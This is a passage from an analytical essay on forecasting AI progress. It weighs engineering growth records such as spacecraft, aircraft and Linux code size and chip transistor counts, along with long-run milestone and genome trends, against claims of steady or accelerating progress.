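The model relates cost to the number of attempts, so forecasting cost by year requires an assumption about how often engineers make them. Suppose that components form clusters of three and that engineers make the same number of attempts every year. Between year 10 and year 100, the total number of attempts rises tenfold and the cost falls by a factor of 2.2. The next fall of that size takes another 900 years. If the total number of attempts instead doubles every two years, the cost halves every six years. In this model,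 a steady doubling time, which the same-rate forecast assumes, requires effort to grow exponentially. Greater interdependence lengthens the doubling time, so with clusters of six the cost would halve every twelve years.

In most real designs some components are more entangled than others. Engineers can improve a component by working on its own cluster or on any other cluster that includes it, so its pace depends on the smallest such cluster. In the long run, the slowest component sets the pace of the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design in which engineers could improve one component only through a cluster of four, while two was enough for the others. That component came to dominate the total cost, which then fell in rare, large steps. (How much of real progress comes in such steps, its lumpiness, is a matter for the historical record.)

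The philosopher David Thorstad has used bottlenecks to argue against very rapid AI progress. Harris (2024) explains in *Summary*, an outline of one of Thorstad's papers, that progress could be slow if any essential input, such as computation or storage, is hard to improve. A commenter replied that developers can often substitute one input for another, for instance by using more computation to produce extra data. How much a bottleneck slows progress therefore depends on how easily developers can replace the scarce input.

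The model is very simple, and real engineers don't choose changes at random. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes it and similar models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Engineers can use scientific discoveries to work out which changes are worth trying. They can also redesign a system so that its parts depend less on one another, whereas in the model the clusters never change.

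Training a neural network avoids most of the difficulty that interdependent parts cause. The network's weights depend heavily on one another, but the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts them all together. This lets the network improve quickly even when its weights are extremely entangled, whereas guessing new values for all of them at random would almost never improve it. The people who design the network and its training software can't make this calculation for most of their choices, so they still work largely by trial and error.

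### If intelligence is a quadratic problem

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a different reason to expect a slowdown, arguing in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* that most interesting problems become disproportionately hard as they grow. Chemists have used computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did then, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the time required grows with the square of the problem's size.

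Naam applied this to the design of minds. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then a designer's reach grows only with the square root of its own:

> capability of the successor = √(capability of the designer)

A system twice as capable as the whole team that made it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as capable as the team. That successor would be about 70 percent as capable as the system that designed it, so each generation would be less capable than the last.

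The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quotes and disputes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He points out that the system could copy itself to produce a successor with 100 percent of its capability. The example also contradicts its own formula, under which a team with a capability of 1 could never have built a system with a capability of 2.

A spreadsheet that one of Naam's readers made for a follow-up post avoids this problem by assuming that a designer at level 1 can build a system at level 2. If difficulty is quadratic, the next three generations would reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4 without passing it. This version still rules out a runaway, but the machines end up well above the people who started the process.

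Gwern also argues against the general idea that hard problems will hold AI back. Theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a good approximation is often enough. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Naam's own example included protein folding, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures without solving the physics exactly.

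The theorems also leave out constant factors. They describe how the work grows with the size of a problem, which is little help in predicting how long a given machine will take. Better code and specialized chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. A designer can also add resources, and Gwern objects that Naam holds them fixed. If the difficulty is quadratic, a hundred times as much computation can solve a problem ten times as large.

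Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can compound. Judging by their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94 percent of games and in about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

Gwern argues convincingly against a hard ceiling, but his case gives less support to anyone who expects a constant rate. Approximation helps most where a slightly worse answer is still useful, as with a delivery route, and less where one wrong detail stops the whole system. Better code gives a large improvement, but developers cannot repeat it indefinitely. If they handle growing difficulty by using more computation, progress continues only as long as somebody pays for it. Naam had no measurement showing that intelligence is a quadratic problem, and took the exponent from chemistry by analogy.

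### Steady progress from growing effort

Economists have measured something close to this growing difficulty in computer chips. Moore's law is roughly the observation that hardware capacity doubles every two years, and for decades it was the standard example of a steady trend. According to Harris, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of the research behind this trend fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept to its schedule only by spending vastly more on people and equipment.

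Their reasoning uses a simple identity:

> rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

If productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level while the rate of progress stayed the same, effort must have grown eighteenfold. Over 43 years, that means effort doubled about every ten years, or grew 7 percent a year. A team with 1971's resources and 2014's productivity would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieved in two.

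Progress can look steady on a chart even when each step is harder than the last, because the chart doesn't show how much effort each step took. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machine intelligence might improve explosively, partly on the grounds that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad objected that the effort had grown over that period. If the same effort had produced each doubling, better designers would probably have shortened the doubling time. Since the doublings were getting harder, part of any improvement in the designers would only have maintained the existing pace.

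Extending Moore's law therefore means assuming that effort will keep growing too. If effort had stopped growing in 2014 and productivity had kept falling with each doubling as before, the doubling time would have risen from two years to four after about five more doublings. Effort can stop growing for reasons unrelated to engineering, such as a shortage of money, electricity or trained people.

Harris also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks. The same research effort can therefore show an exponential trend when measured in transistors and a linear one when measured by performance on such tasks.

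None of this shows that AI progress must slow. Jaime Sevilla, an AI forecaster, replied under Harris's summary that standard models of economic growth predict acceleration despite strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do most of the useful work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, because fast enough growth in effort outweighs them.

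Two fields that progressed at the same rate can need quite different forecasts. A field that doubled its output every six years with a constant staff can probably keep that pace for a while on its present budget. If another field needed twice as many engineers for each doubling, its past rate came largely from hiring, and anyone who projects that rate forward has to explain where the additional engineers will come from.

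## What engineering records show about past rates

To explain a field's growth, a forecaster needs to know how large its systems were and how much work went into them. Engineers have kept fairly good records of size. They have counted lines of code in spacecraft since the 1960s, in airliners and fighter aircraft, and in Linux, the operating-system kernel inside most servers and phones. They have also counted the transistors on chips for half a century. Records of effort are far worse, and some figures that look like measured effort are calculated from size.

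### How fast the systems grew

NASA's figure of tenfold growth in flight software every ten years is based on ten robotic and three crewed spacecraft from 1968 to 2005. *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) lists their line counts. Mariner 6 had 30 lines of code in 1969, Viking had 5,000 in 1975, Voyager had 3,000 in 1977, and Galileo had 8,000 in 1989. Pathfinder had 175,000 in 1997, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had 545,000 in 2005.

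The doubling time for spacecraft code depends heavily on which spacecraft the calculation starts from. From Mariner 6, which had thirty lines of code, to the Mars orbiter, code size doubled about every two and a half years. Starting from Viking instead gives a doubling time of 4.4 years, which changes a forecast that needs ten doublings from 25 years to 44. The last three robotic missions on the list, from 2003 to 2005, all have about the same amount of code.

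The series for crewed spacecraft has three data points: Apollo with 8,500 lines of code, the Space Shuttle with 470,000 and the International Space Station with 1.5 million. Engineers expected the Orion capsule to need more than a million lines, a level the station had already passed in 1989.

At some NASA centres, software size showed no growth trend. Missions at Goddard Space Flight Center between 1997 and 2009 ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines of code, in no chronological order. Engineers there weren't surprised, because many of Goddard's science missions are similar. They expected a jump for LISA, a planned group of three spacecraft flying in formation, which needed twice as many control modes and sensors. Software grew where missions became more ambitious, so NASA's growth rate partly measures what mission planners asked for. Goddard's programmers may have been able to write much larger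 systems than its missions needed.

For aircraft, the usual figure is a doubling every four years. It comes from a programme of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a cooperative of aerospace companies, government agencies and universities. Ward (2012), in *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*, plots the natural logarithm of code size for Airbus and Boeing airliners and fits a straight line with a slope of 0.17718 per year:

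> doubling time = ln 2 / 0.17718 ≈ 3.9 years

AVSI's *Exponential System Complexity* claims that this trend has lasted at least five decades, but Ward's own data do not fit that very well. His equation matches the Airbus models from the A310 of 1983 onwards, but it implies nearly 80,000 lines for 1974, when the first A300 entered service with about 5,000. Between those two models, Airbus's code must have doubled about every year and a half, much faster than the equation implies. The newest airliners labelled on the chart, the Airbus A330/340 and the Boeing 777, date from the first half of the 1990s, so the chart can't show whether the trend continued after that. Yet *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009), a report on the same programme, dates the start of the four-year doubling to the mid-1990s.

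AVSI's figures for fighter aircraft show that code size grew more slowly after the F-22. The F-22 had 126 times as much code as the F-16, which first flew twenty years earlier, so code size doubled about every 2.9 years. The F-35 flew twelve years after the F-22 with 1.4 times as much code, which implies a doubling time of about 25 years. Dvorak lists 5.7 million lines for the F-35 and either 1.7 million or 2.5 million for the F-22, depending on the page. Even the higher F-22 figure implies that code size more than doubled between the two aircraft, which is faster growth than AVSI's figures show.

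Linux has grown more slowly than any of these. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* reports that its source code passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million early in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) gives the exact count as 40,063,856. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, a blog post by sk that compares several ways of counting, reports a total of 43,179,595 by the end of June 2026.

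These figures fit a straight line better than an exponential. Linux gained about 2.1 million lines a year over the first period and 2.2 million a year over the second. Because the total keeps rising, a similar yearly addition is a shrinking percentage of it, and the doubling time has lengthened from just under ten years to about thirteen. An exponential fitted to the first decade would already overestimate the number of lines.

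Chips have the steadiest record. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, a chip for training neural networks, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2022 | 41% | 2.0 years | 20 years | Chip makers |
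| NASA spacecraft (trend line) | 1968–2005 | 26% | 3.0 years | 30 years | Dvorak |
| US fighters, F-4A to F-22 | 1960–2000 | 20% | 3.7 years | 37 years | Dvorak |
| Airliners (trend line) | 1970s–1990s | 19% | 3.9 years | 39 years | Ward |
| Linux | 2015–2025 | 7.5% | 9.6 years | 96 years | Leemhuis |
| Linux | 2025–2026 | 5.5% | 13 years | 130 years | Tom's Hardware, sk |

If machine intelligence needs a thousand times today's complexity, it is 20 to 130 years away at the rates in these records. There is little reason to average the rates, because they describe growth in different things. Even the same set of aircraft can give two rates. Between the F-4 and the F-22, code grew 1,700-fold, while the share of the pilot's functions that software provided rose from 8 to 80 percent. By the second measure, software's contribution doubled about every twelve years, and it can't double again because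 it would exceed 100 percent.

### What the line counts include

The NASA study warned against treating size as complexity, and even the size ratio depends on how code is counted. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication on project management, compares Apollo's 36,000 words of assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one machine operation, with a million lines of high-level code on Orion. By those counts, Orion's software is about 28 times as large as Apollo's. With Dvorak's count of 8,500 lines for Apollo, it is nearly 120 times as large. A line of high-level code also usually does more work than one machine instruction. If it does five times as much, the ratio of 28 becomes about 140. ASK Magazine adds that it may not be fair to compare spacecraft design in the sixties with today's, citing newer styles of programming and the spread of firmware, the software built into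 hardware devices.

Abstraction lets programmers write in terms that hide the detail beneath them. *The past, present, and future of the model-based digital design thread* (Eremenko, 2019) traces it back to SAGE, an American air defence system of the 1950s that ran on some 100,000 machine instructions. High-level languages arrived by the end of that decade, and later tools generated code from a programmer's description of what the program should do. A better language makes a program shorter without making it do less. Code generators can make programs longer without anyone writing more, and Dvorak found that some NASA projects counted the generated code while others counted only the input to the generator. It is similarly unclear what to count when AI writes the code.

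Linux includes a lot of code that is long but not intricate. Its driver for AMD graphics hardware has about 6.35 million lines, and much of it is generated tables describing the hardware. One of sk's counting tools also reports branch points, which are roughly the places where a program can take different paths. Linux's ordinary C files have one every eight lines. Its C header files, which mostly hold definitions, have one every 127 lines, and 1.7 million lines of hardware descriptions have 36 in total. The headers and hardware descriptions together make up nearly a third of the kernel's code, and they are closer to data tables than to programs with complex logic.

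Measures such as branch counts improve on lines of code less than one might hope. Mens (2016), in *Research trends in structural software complexity*, reviews decades of attempts to measure complexity and finds no consensus even on what software complexity is. Several of the best-known measures correlate strongly with line counts. In one comparison that Mens cites, line and branch counts predicted which modules would contain faults better than a more elaborate measure based on information flow did. Mens accepts size as a first indicator but notes that two systems of similar size can differ a lot in complexity. Line counts are therefore reasonable for comparing successive versions of similar systems, but much less so for comparing an airliner with an operating system.

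Reuse affects the counts too. If a team writes a fraction of its system and gets the rest free from earlier projects, then:

> system delivered per hour of work = lines written per hour / (1 − reused share)

A team that reuses 90 percent of its code delivers ten times as much as one that starts from nothing, and a team that reuses 95 percent delivers twenty times as much, even though neither writes new code any faster. These are real productivity gains, since the customer gets a working system either way. The gains are limited because reused code has to be adapted to each new system. If adapting a line takes a twentieth of the work of writing one, reuse can raise output at most twentyfold.

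NASA's engineers had mixed feelings about reusing software. Commercial packages included features that a mission didn't need, and these interacted with the features it did need, which made testing harder. Managers liked software that had already flown, even when it had caused some of the problems on earlier missions.

### Separating staff from productivity

The size of what a team delivers in a given time is the number of people multiplied by the output of each. When quantities multiply, their rates of doubling add:

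> 1/doubling time of size = 1/doubling time of staff + 1/doubling time of productivity

If the systems a company delivers double in size every 4 years and its staff doubles every 6, then over 12 years the systems grow eightfold and the staff fourfold, so productivity doubles. A forecaster who mistook the growth in system size for improvement in engineering would expect productivity to grow eightfold. If the staff had also doubled every 4 years, productivity would not have risen.

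Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubles every six years. With aircraft software doubling every four years, the same formula implies that staff doubled every twelve. Checking this would require data on the hours that programmers worked on each aircraft.

AVSI appears to supply something of the kind. It lists the development effort for each aircraft alongside its size, and says that the F-22 took 204 times the effort of the F-16 for 126 times the code. These are estimates, however, and nearly all of them fit one formula:

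> effort ratio = size ratio^1.1

For the F-22, the formula gives 126^1.1, or 204. For the F-35, which had 177 times the F-16's code, it gives 297, and AVSI lists 298. The formula also fits the Airbus models and the Boeing 777. The one clear exception is the Boeing 737-400, for which AVSI lists a ratio of 2.7 and the formula gives 2.0. Ward's slides cite COCOMO II, a standard method of estimating software costs from line counts, as the source of their cost figures. The usual exponent in COCOMO II is very close to 1.1.

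The figures therefore contain no independent information about effort. They assume that larger programs take slightly more effort per line and that everything else stays the same, including the programmers' tools. Dividing size by effort makes productivity appear to have fallen by almost 40 percent between the F-16 and the F-22, but the result would be the same if both aircraft had been built in the same year. The $1.47 billion estimate for rebuilding Linux, which sk got from a counting tool, has the same problem.

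NASA could not have supplied better figures at the time. Dvorak found no consistency in how its centres collected software measurements, or even within a single centre. The study does say that software had become about a thousand times larger since 1968, while its cost stayed a small fraction of mission budgets. That suggests a large gain in productivity, but the size of the gain depends on how many more programmers NASA was paying for:

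| Growth in staff over 40 years | Growth in productivity | Productivity doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000-fold | 4 years |
| Tenfold | 100-fold | 6 years |
| Hundredfold | Tenfold | 12 years |

Kurzweil's estimate fits if the staff grew tenfold. Nothing in the study says whether it did.

The Linux project publishes its number of contributors. Corbet (2024), in *Development statistics for the 6.10 kernel*, counted 1,918 developers for a version that took nine weeks, and sk reports more than 2,000 for a version released in 2026. Each version adds about 400,000 lines on average, or roughly 200 per developer. If the number of contributors and the lines added both stay about the same, output per developer, measured in lines, isn't growing.

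Linux's statistics don't show that its programmers have stopped getting better, because they don't measure how much working system a person can deliver, which is what Kurzweil was estimating. Contributors range from full-time employees to people who fix one bug. Much of their work is changing existing code, and some of the most useful work is deleting it. When developers began dropping support for the i486, a processor from 1989, they removed more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code from one version, and a net line count treats this as negative output.

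His figure has survived partly because none of these records is good enough to refute it. A proper test would track both staff hours and delivered function for decades, using the same definitions throughout.

### Why chips outpaced aircraft

The semiconductor industry did compare size with productivity, and the result alarmed it. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 percent a year, while the number that one designer could handle in a month was growing by 21 percent. The industry called the difference the design productivity gap. In doubling times, complexity doubled every 1.5 years and productivity every 3.6, so by the formula:

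> 1/1.5 − 1/3.6 ≈ 1/2.6

Design teams would have had to double every 2.6 years to keep up with transistor counts, growing about fourteenfold in a decade. No company can hire at that rate for long. Chip makers avoided much of that hiring by reusing whole blocks of circuitry and giving more of each chip to memory, which repeats one small design millions of times. Transistor counts kept growing partly because each transistor needed less new design.

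Designers' productivity still grew by 21 percent a year, faster than the 12 percent Kurzweil estimated for software. It is also the only series here that directly measures output against designers' time, although counting transistors per designer overstates progress when many of the transistors are copies.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the case for META, a programme to speed up the design of military vehicles, with a chart that plotted months spent on design, integration and testing against complexity. The time rose steeply with complexity for aircraft, more gently for cars, and hardly at all for chips. The chart measured complexity as the number of parts plus the number of lines of code, so a rivet counted as much as a line of flight-control software. This makes the positions of individual systems doubtful, but such a large difference in slope is hard to explain by the choice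 of units alone.

Eremenko, who has worked at DARPA and Airbus, explains why aircraft are different. Engineers divide an aircraft into subsystems, specify how they will connect, and let separate teams design each one. Once assembled, the subsystems also affect one another in ways nobody specified, through vibration, leaking heat or electromagnetic interference. Aircraft have become more complicated without becoming much bigger, so their parts sit closer together and these effects multiply. The interacting subsystems resemble McNerney and colleagues' clusters, except that engineers don't know about some of the connections until they test the aircraft.

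Feiler and colleagues report that engineers introduce 70 percent of faults early in development but find 80 percent of them at integration testing or later, when a repair costs at least sixteen times as much. Their programme was meant to have engineers connect detailed models of the subsystems and find the conflicts before building anything.

META and its parent programme, Adaptive Vehicle Make, pursued a similar idea with a more ambitious target. DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview* describes the goal as making development at least five times faster, inspired by the gains that earlier investment had brought to chip design. Engineers would assemble vehicles from a library of component models and test them in simulation, and a reconfigurable factory would build them. The programme produced design software, a library of more than a thousand components and a test rig for a vehicle's chassis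 and drive system. It began handing its work over to a manufacturing institute in 2014. *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post, infers that it ended without producing the amphibious fighting vehicle it had planned. The programme's cancellation doesn't prove that the idea was wrong, but there is no sign that the development of aircraft or armoured vehicles has caught up with that of chips.

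Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found evidence that more complex systems take longer to develop, but also that the trend towards longer development is confined to a few high-profile defence programmes. It would therefore be wrong to treat the slowest fighter projects as typical of all military engineering.

Cost has limited aircraft more visibly. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, joked that if the price of a fighter kept growing at its past rate, the whole American defence budget would buy one aircraft in 2054. Eremenko added newer fighters to Augustine's chart, and they stayed close to the line. Ward's programme stopped its own trend for airliners at 27 million lines of code, because it estimated that writing even that much would have cost more than $10 billion. The trend would have reached 299 million by about 2020. The people who publicized the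 four-year doubling evidently did not expect it to continue without a change in method.

### Can people manage a billion lines?

Thomas Ray, a biologist known for evolving small programs inside a computer, made a forecast that we can now check. In a passage quoted in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray cited failures in satellites, space probes and operating systems as signs that engineers were near the limit of what they could design. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines of code, and he thought it unlikely that people could "produce and manage software with hundreds of millions or billions of lines".

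Kurzweil replied that complex software lands aircraft and monitors patients with very few failures, and that brain-like AI would not need billions of lines of code. Neither point shows that a billion lines would be manageable.

In 2016 two Google engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, described the company's main code repository, the shared store where its programmers keep their work. It held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and about 25,000 developers used it. Taken literally, Ray's claim was wrong within about a decade, because people had produced billions of lines and were managing them well enough to run one of the world's largest companies.

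The repository is only partly a single system. It contains the code for search, maps, email and many other products, and a mistake in the maps code need not affect email. But these products share libraries, and an error in a library that thousands of programs use could break many of them at once. Google kept everything in one place partly so that an engineer could change a library and everything that depends on it in a single step. The repository is more interdependent than a collection of unrelated programs, but much less so than the software of one spacecraft. It refutes Ray's claim about managing code, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a two-billion-line program in which every part relies on the others.

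Defect rates help explain why the difference matters. Dvorak assumes that about one defect per thousand lines normally remains after testing, or one per ten thousand with an exceptionally good process. At those rates, two billion lines would contain between 200,000 and two million defects. A company with many separate services can tolerate that many, because most defects affect one service and engineers can fix them the same day. A spacecraft with a million lines would have about a thousand defects at the normal rate, and Dvorak estimates that nine of them could be fatal.

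NASA's study therefore recommended containing faults as well as preventing them. Carmakers, for example, design cars to switch to a simpler control program that will get them home when the elaborate one malfunctions. The study recommended making the fallback about a tenth the size, so that engineers can check it much more thoroughly. Such methods allow systems to grow beyond the size at which anyone could get every line right, provided the designers can keep one fault from spreading to everything else.

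Age also makes large programs harder to manage. The computer scientist Manny Lehman studied how programs change over their lifetimes, and his findings became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution. He found that a program in real-world use must keep changing or it becomes less useful, and that it must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users. New legislation, new hardware and unexpected uses force changes that the original designers did not plan for. Under the law of increasing complexity, which Mens quotes, a program also becomes more complex as it evolves unless somebody works to prevent it.

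These laws complicate the growth series in two ways. Some growth comes from keeping an old program useful, as when Linux gains a driver for each new device, and would happen even if programmers learned nothing. A larger stock of old code also takes more work to maintain, which leaves less effort for anything new. Potvin and Levenberg described this at Google, where unnecessary dependencies built up and the company had to invest in tools and clean-up to keep the code healthy. Adding a steady two million lines a year to Linux may be a respectable achievement if maintaining the other forty million takes more and more work.

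### Putting a learned system on the chart

All of these series except the last count detail that people specified, directly or through a tool. The size of these written systems has doubled every three to four years in aerospace and every ten years or more in Linux. These rates don't show that a learned system will grow at the same pace, because a network like the digit-reading one can grow tenfold while its training program hardly changes.

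The exception, transistors per chip, matters for AI because training depends on computing power, and more transistors have been a large part of how computing became cheaper. If Sutton is right about computation, the two-year doubling is a better guide to AI progress than anything in the software records. But it measures an input, and nobody can tell from the number of transistors on a chip how capable a network trained on it will be. Developers can also buy more chips, so the computing power used to train a single model grows faster than the number of transistors per chip.

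The software records apply more directly to the code that AI developers still write by hand, but which record is relevant depends on the type of code. Training environments can grow much as Linux's drivers do, while the software that coordinates a training run is closer to flight software.

A language model might sit below a 1980s aircraft on Ward's chart of airliners if we counted only its training program. But it would sit far above every aircraft that Ward's line covers if we also counted each of its weights as a line of code.

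## Long-run trends and sudden jumps

None of these engineering records starts much before 1960, so they are too short to show how often steady trends break. Some researchers have therefore tried to trace complexity through all of human history, or even all of evolution. They can't use lines of code over such long periods, and their conclusions depend heavily on which measure they choose instead.

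### Counting turning points

Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurist, infers complexity from the dates of turning points in history. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, narrowed the study to human history, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI. His method goes like this:

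1. Collect important events. Modis found 128, from the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, a list that Modis made with a colleague, 25 events from ChatGPT, and a few suggestions from other scientists.
2. Group the events that happened at about the same time. This produces 14 milestones, each with the average date of its cluster.
3. Define a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone.
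4. Assume that all 14 milestones are equally important, and solve for complexity:

> complexity added = importance / years until the next milestone

For example, the cluster that includes electricity, cars and Einstein's physics dates from about 1900, and the one with nuclear energy and the transistor came about 50 years later. If every milestone has an importance of 1, the earlier cluster added 1/50, or 0.02 units of complexity. If the gap had been 25 years, it would have added 0.04. Modis's own dates give these values for the latest milestones:

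| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | not yet known | not yet known |

Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the values. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI, after which each milestone adds less than the one before and takes longer to arrive. He expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052, another between 2085 and 2092, and a third between 2142 and 2163. Modis (2026) again suggests that complexity may be at a historical peak.

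The curve shows how much complexity each milestone adds, so the total would keep rising after the peak, but more slowly. Modis says that complexity will decline because he uses "complexity" for the rate at which the total grows, and associates the total with entropy, a measure of disorder. The total matters more for forecasting what engineers will be able to build.

### A peak or a singularity?

This method's results depend almost entirely on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Under that assumption, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one, whatever the technologies are. By this measure, the Internet and the human genome added about twice as much complexity as electricity, radio, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane put together, only because the next milestone came sooner.

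For the same reason, nobody can calculate how much complexity AI has added until the next milestone arrives. AI will have added 0.1 units if that happens in 2033, nearly three times as much as the Internet, but only 0.02 if it happens in 2073. AI is near the top of the curve because Modis forecasts that the milestone will arrive in about 2051, so its position there isn't evidence for the forecast.

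Every gap in Modis's series is shorter than the one before, so the calculated complexity has risen at every step. He has some evidence that the gaps are shrinking more slowly. Over the whole series, each gap is on average about 45 percent as long as the previous one. At that rate, the 127-year gap after the Industrial Revolution should have been followed by gaps of about 57, 26 and 12 years. The actual gaps are 55, 44 and 28 years. The case for a peak depends largely on the last two gaps being longer than expected.

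If the gaps went back to shrinking at the average rate, the next milestone would come about 13 years after AI, the one after that 6 years later, and so on. These gaps add up to only 23 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2046. A list of historical events can produce a singularity in this way. The date is very close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the match means little, because using only the latest ratio, 28/44, instead of the average moves the date to 2072.

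In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fell near a straight line, which he took as evidence of accelerating progress. He shared much of his data with Modis, because one of his fifteen lists was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

They could reach opposite conclusions because the first half of a bell curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* makes this point about Modis's earlier data, which fit either the first half of an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity. Modis notes that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential. Only the few points after the Renaissance can therefore distinguish the two curves, and their dates depend on how events were grouped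 into clusters.

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that an exponential fitted to his 2002 data predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve predicted the next milestone around 2033. He now dates it to 2023, 15 years later than the exponential predicted and 10 years earlier than the S-curve did. He treats this as support for his theory, but the S-curve's prediction was only slightly closer and still far too late.

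Whether a milestone has appeared is also a matter of opinion. Modis raised a serious objection to his own method, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. He gave the example of somebody who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. Suppose that a historian lists events from 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years ago. The gaps halve each time, so history seems to be accelerating towards the present, just as it would have seemed to accelerate towards 1500 for a historian who made the same kind of list then.

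Modis replies that people don't forget the greatest turning points, and that his forecast depends mainly on the last six, all since the Renaissance. This reduces the problem of forgotten events, but people can also overrate recent ones, and AI is on the list because Modis judged it comparable to the Internet. The lists also aren't independent checks on one another. ChatGPT learned from what people had written about history, and Modis edited the list it produced. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but he credits four scientists with suggestions, two of them laureates, and each added only one or two events to a list he had shown them.

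Lanier complained that Kurzweil's charts put the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms half a billion years ago, on the same curve as modern technology. He showed how easily a choice of events can suggest the opposite trend. A list that starts with Sputnik, Apollo and the Space Shuttle and ends with a few failed Mars missions makes space exploration look as if it is winding down. He also imagined dinosaurs debating a trend towards larger bodies, with a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

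Milestone lists leave too much choice over what to include to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A forecast that AI will follow the past rate of progress requires an estimate of that rate that stays roughly the same when someone else chooses the data.

### From genomes to patents

Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, used a more definite measure, the length of an organism's functional DNA, without repetition. Total DNA would be as misleading as a raw line count, since some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than people do. Sharov and Gordon compared the functional DNA of major groups of organisms with the dates when those groups first appeared, and found that it doubled about every 376 million years. They suggest that genomes grow exponentially because existing genes help new ones survive and provide copies that evolution can adapt.

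Sharov and Gordon extended the trend in genome size back to a single base pair and estimated that life began 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Because Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, they concluded that life started elsewhere and probably reached Earth as bacterial spores. Some biologists have suggested that genomes instead grew faster at first because the earliest organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon think early growth was slower, if anything, because primitive cells had no reliable way to copy genes. Nobody has a genome from that period to check. Extending even a steady trend this far requires a lot of confidence that the growth rate didn't change.

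The trend fails in the other direction too. The genomes of fish and mammals differ little by this measure, and those of mice and people not at all. Sharov and Gordon argue that minds, language and books took over from genes as the main store of complexity, so they switch to other measures:

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Functional DNA | 376 million years |
| Brain size in human ancestors and their relatives | 3.2 million years |
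| Number of Chinese characters | about 800 years |
| Patents | about 25 years |
| Scientific publications, 1900–1960 | 15 years |

They see enormous acceleration, but each faster rate comes from a different measure, and nobody knows how to convert between measures such as brain mass and the number of Chinese characters. They estimate from publications and patents that the complexity of human civilization doubles about every 20 years, and they expect that to continue.

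Sharov and Gordon warn against mistaking the growth of a single technology for growth in the complexity of civilization. Money flows to whichever industry is holding the others back, so that industry grows unusually fast until it is no longer the bottleneck. Computer speed and DNA sequencing had doubled about every year, while Sharov and Gordon estimated that the complexity of civilization doubles about every 20 years.

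This is a good reason not to use a chart of processor speeds to predict the transformation of society. But it doesn't follow that AI must progress at civilization's rate, because AI is also a technology and can attract a great deal of money. Sharov and Gordon also thought that computation had become a cheap commodity and that further progress in computing would be less revolutionary. That looks wrong now that developers of neural networks have found uses for much more computation.

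With world economic output, we can at least use the same measure throughout. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted estimates of output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another period could begin within a century, with output doubling within days. We can't infer much from two transitions, but a forecast made early in the farming period that growth would continue at its past rate would have been right for thousands of years and then far too low.

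### How much progress comes in jumps?

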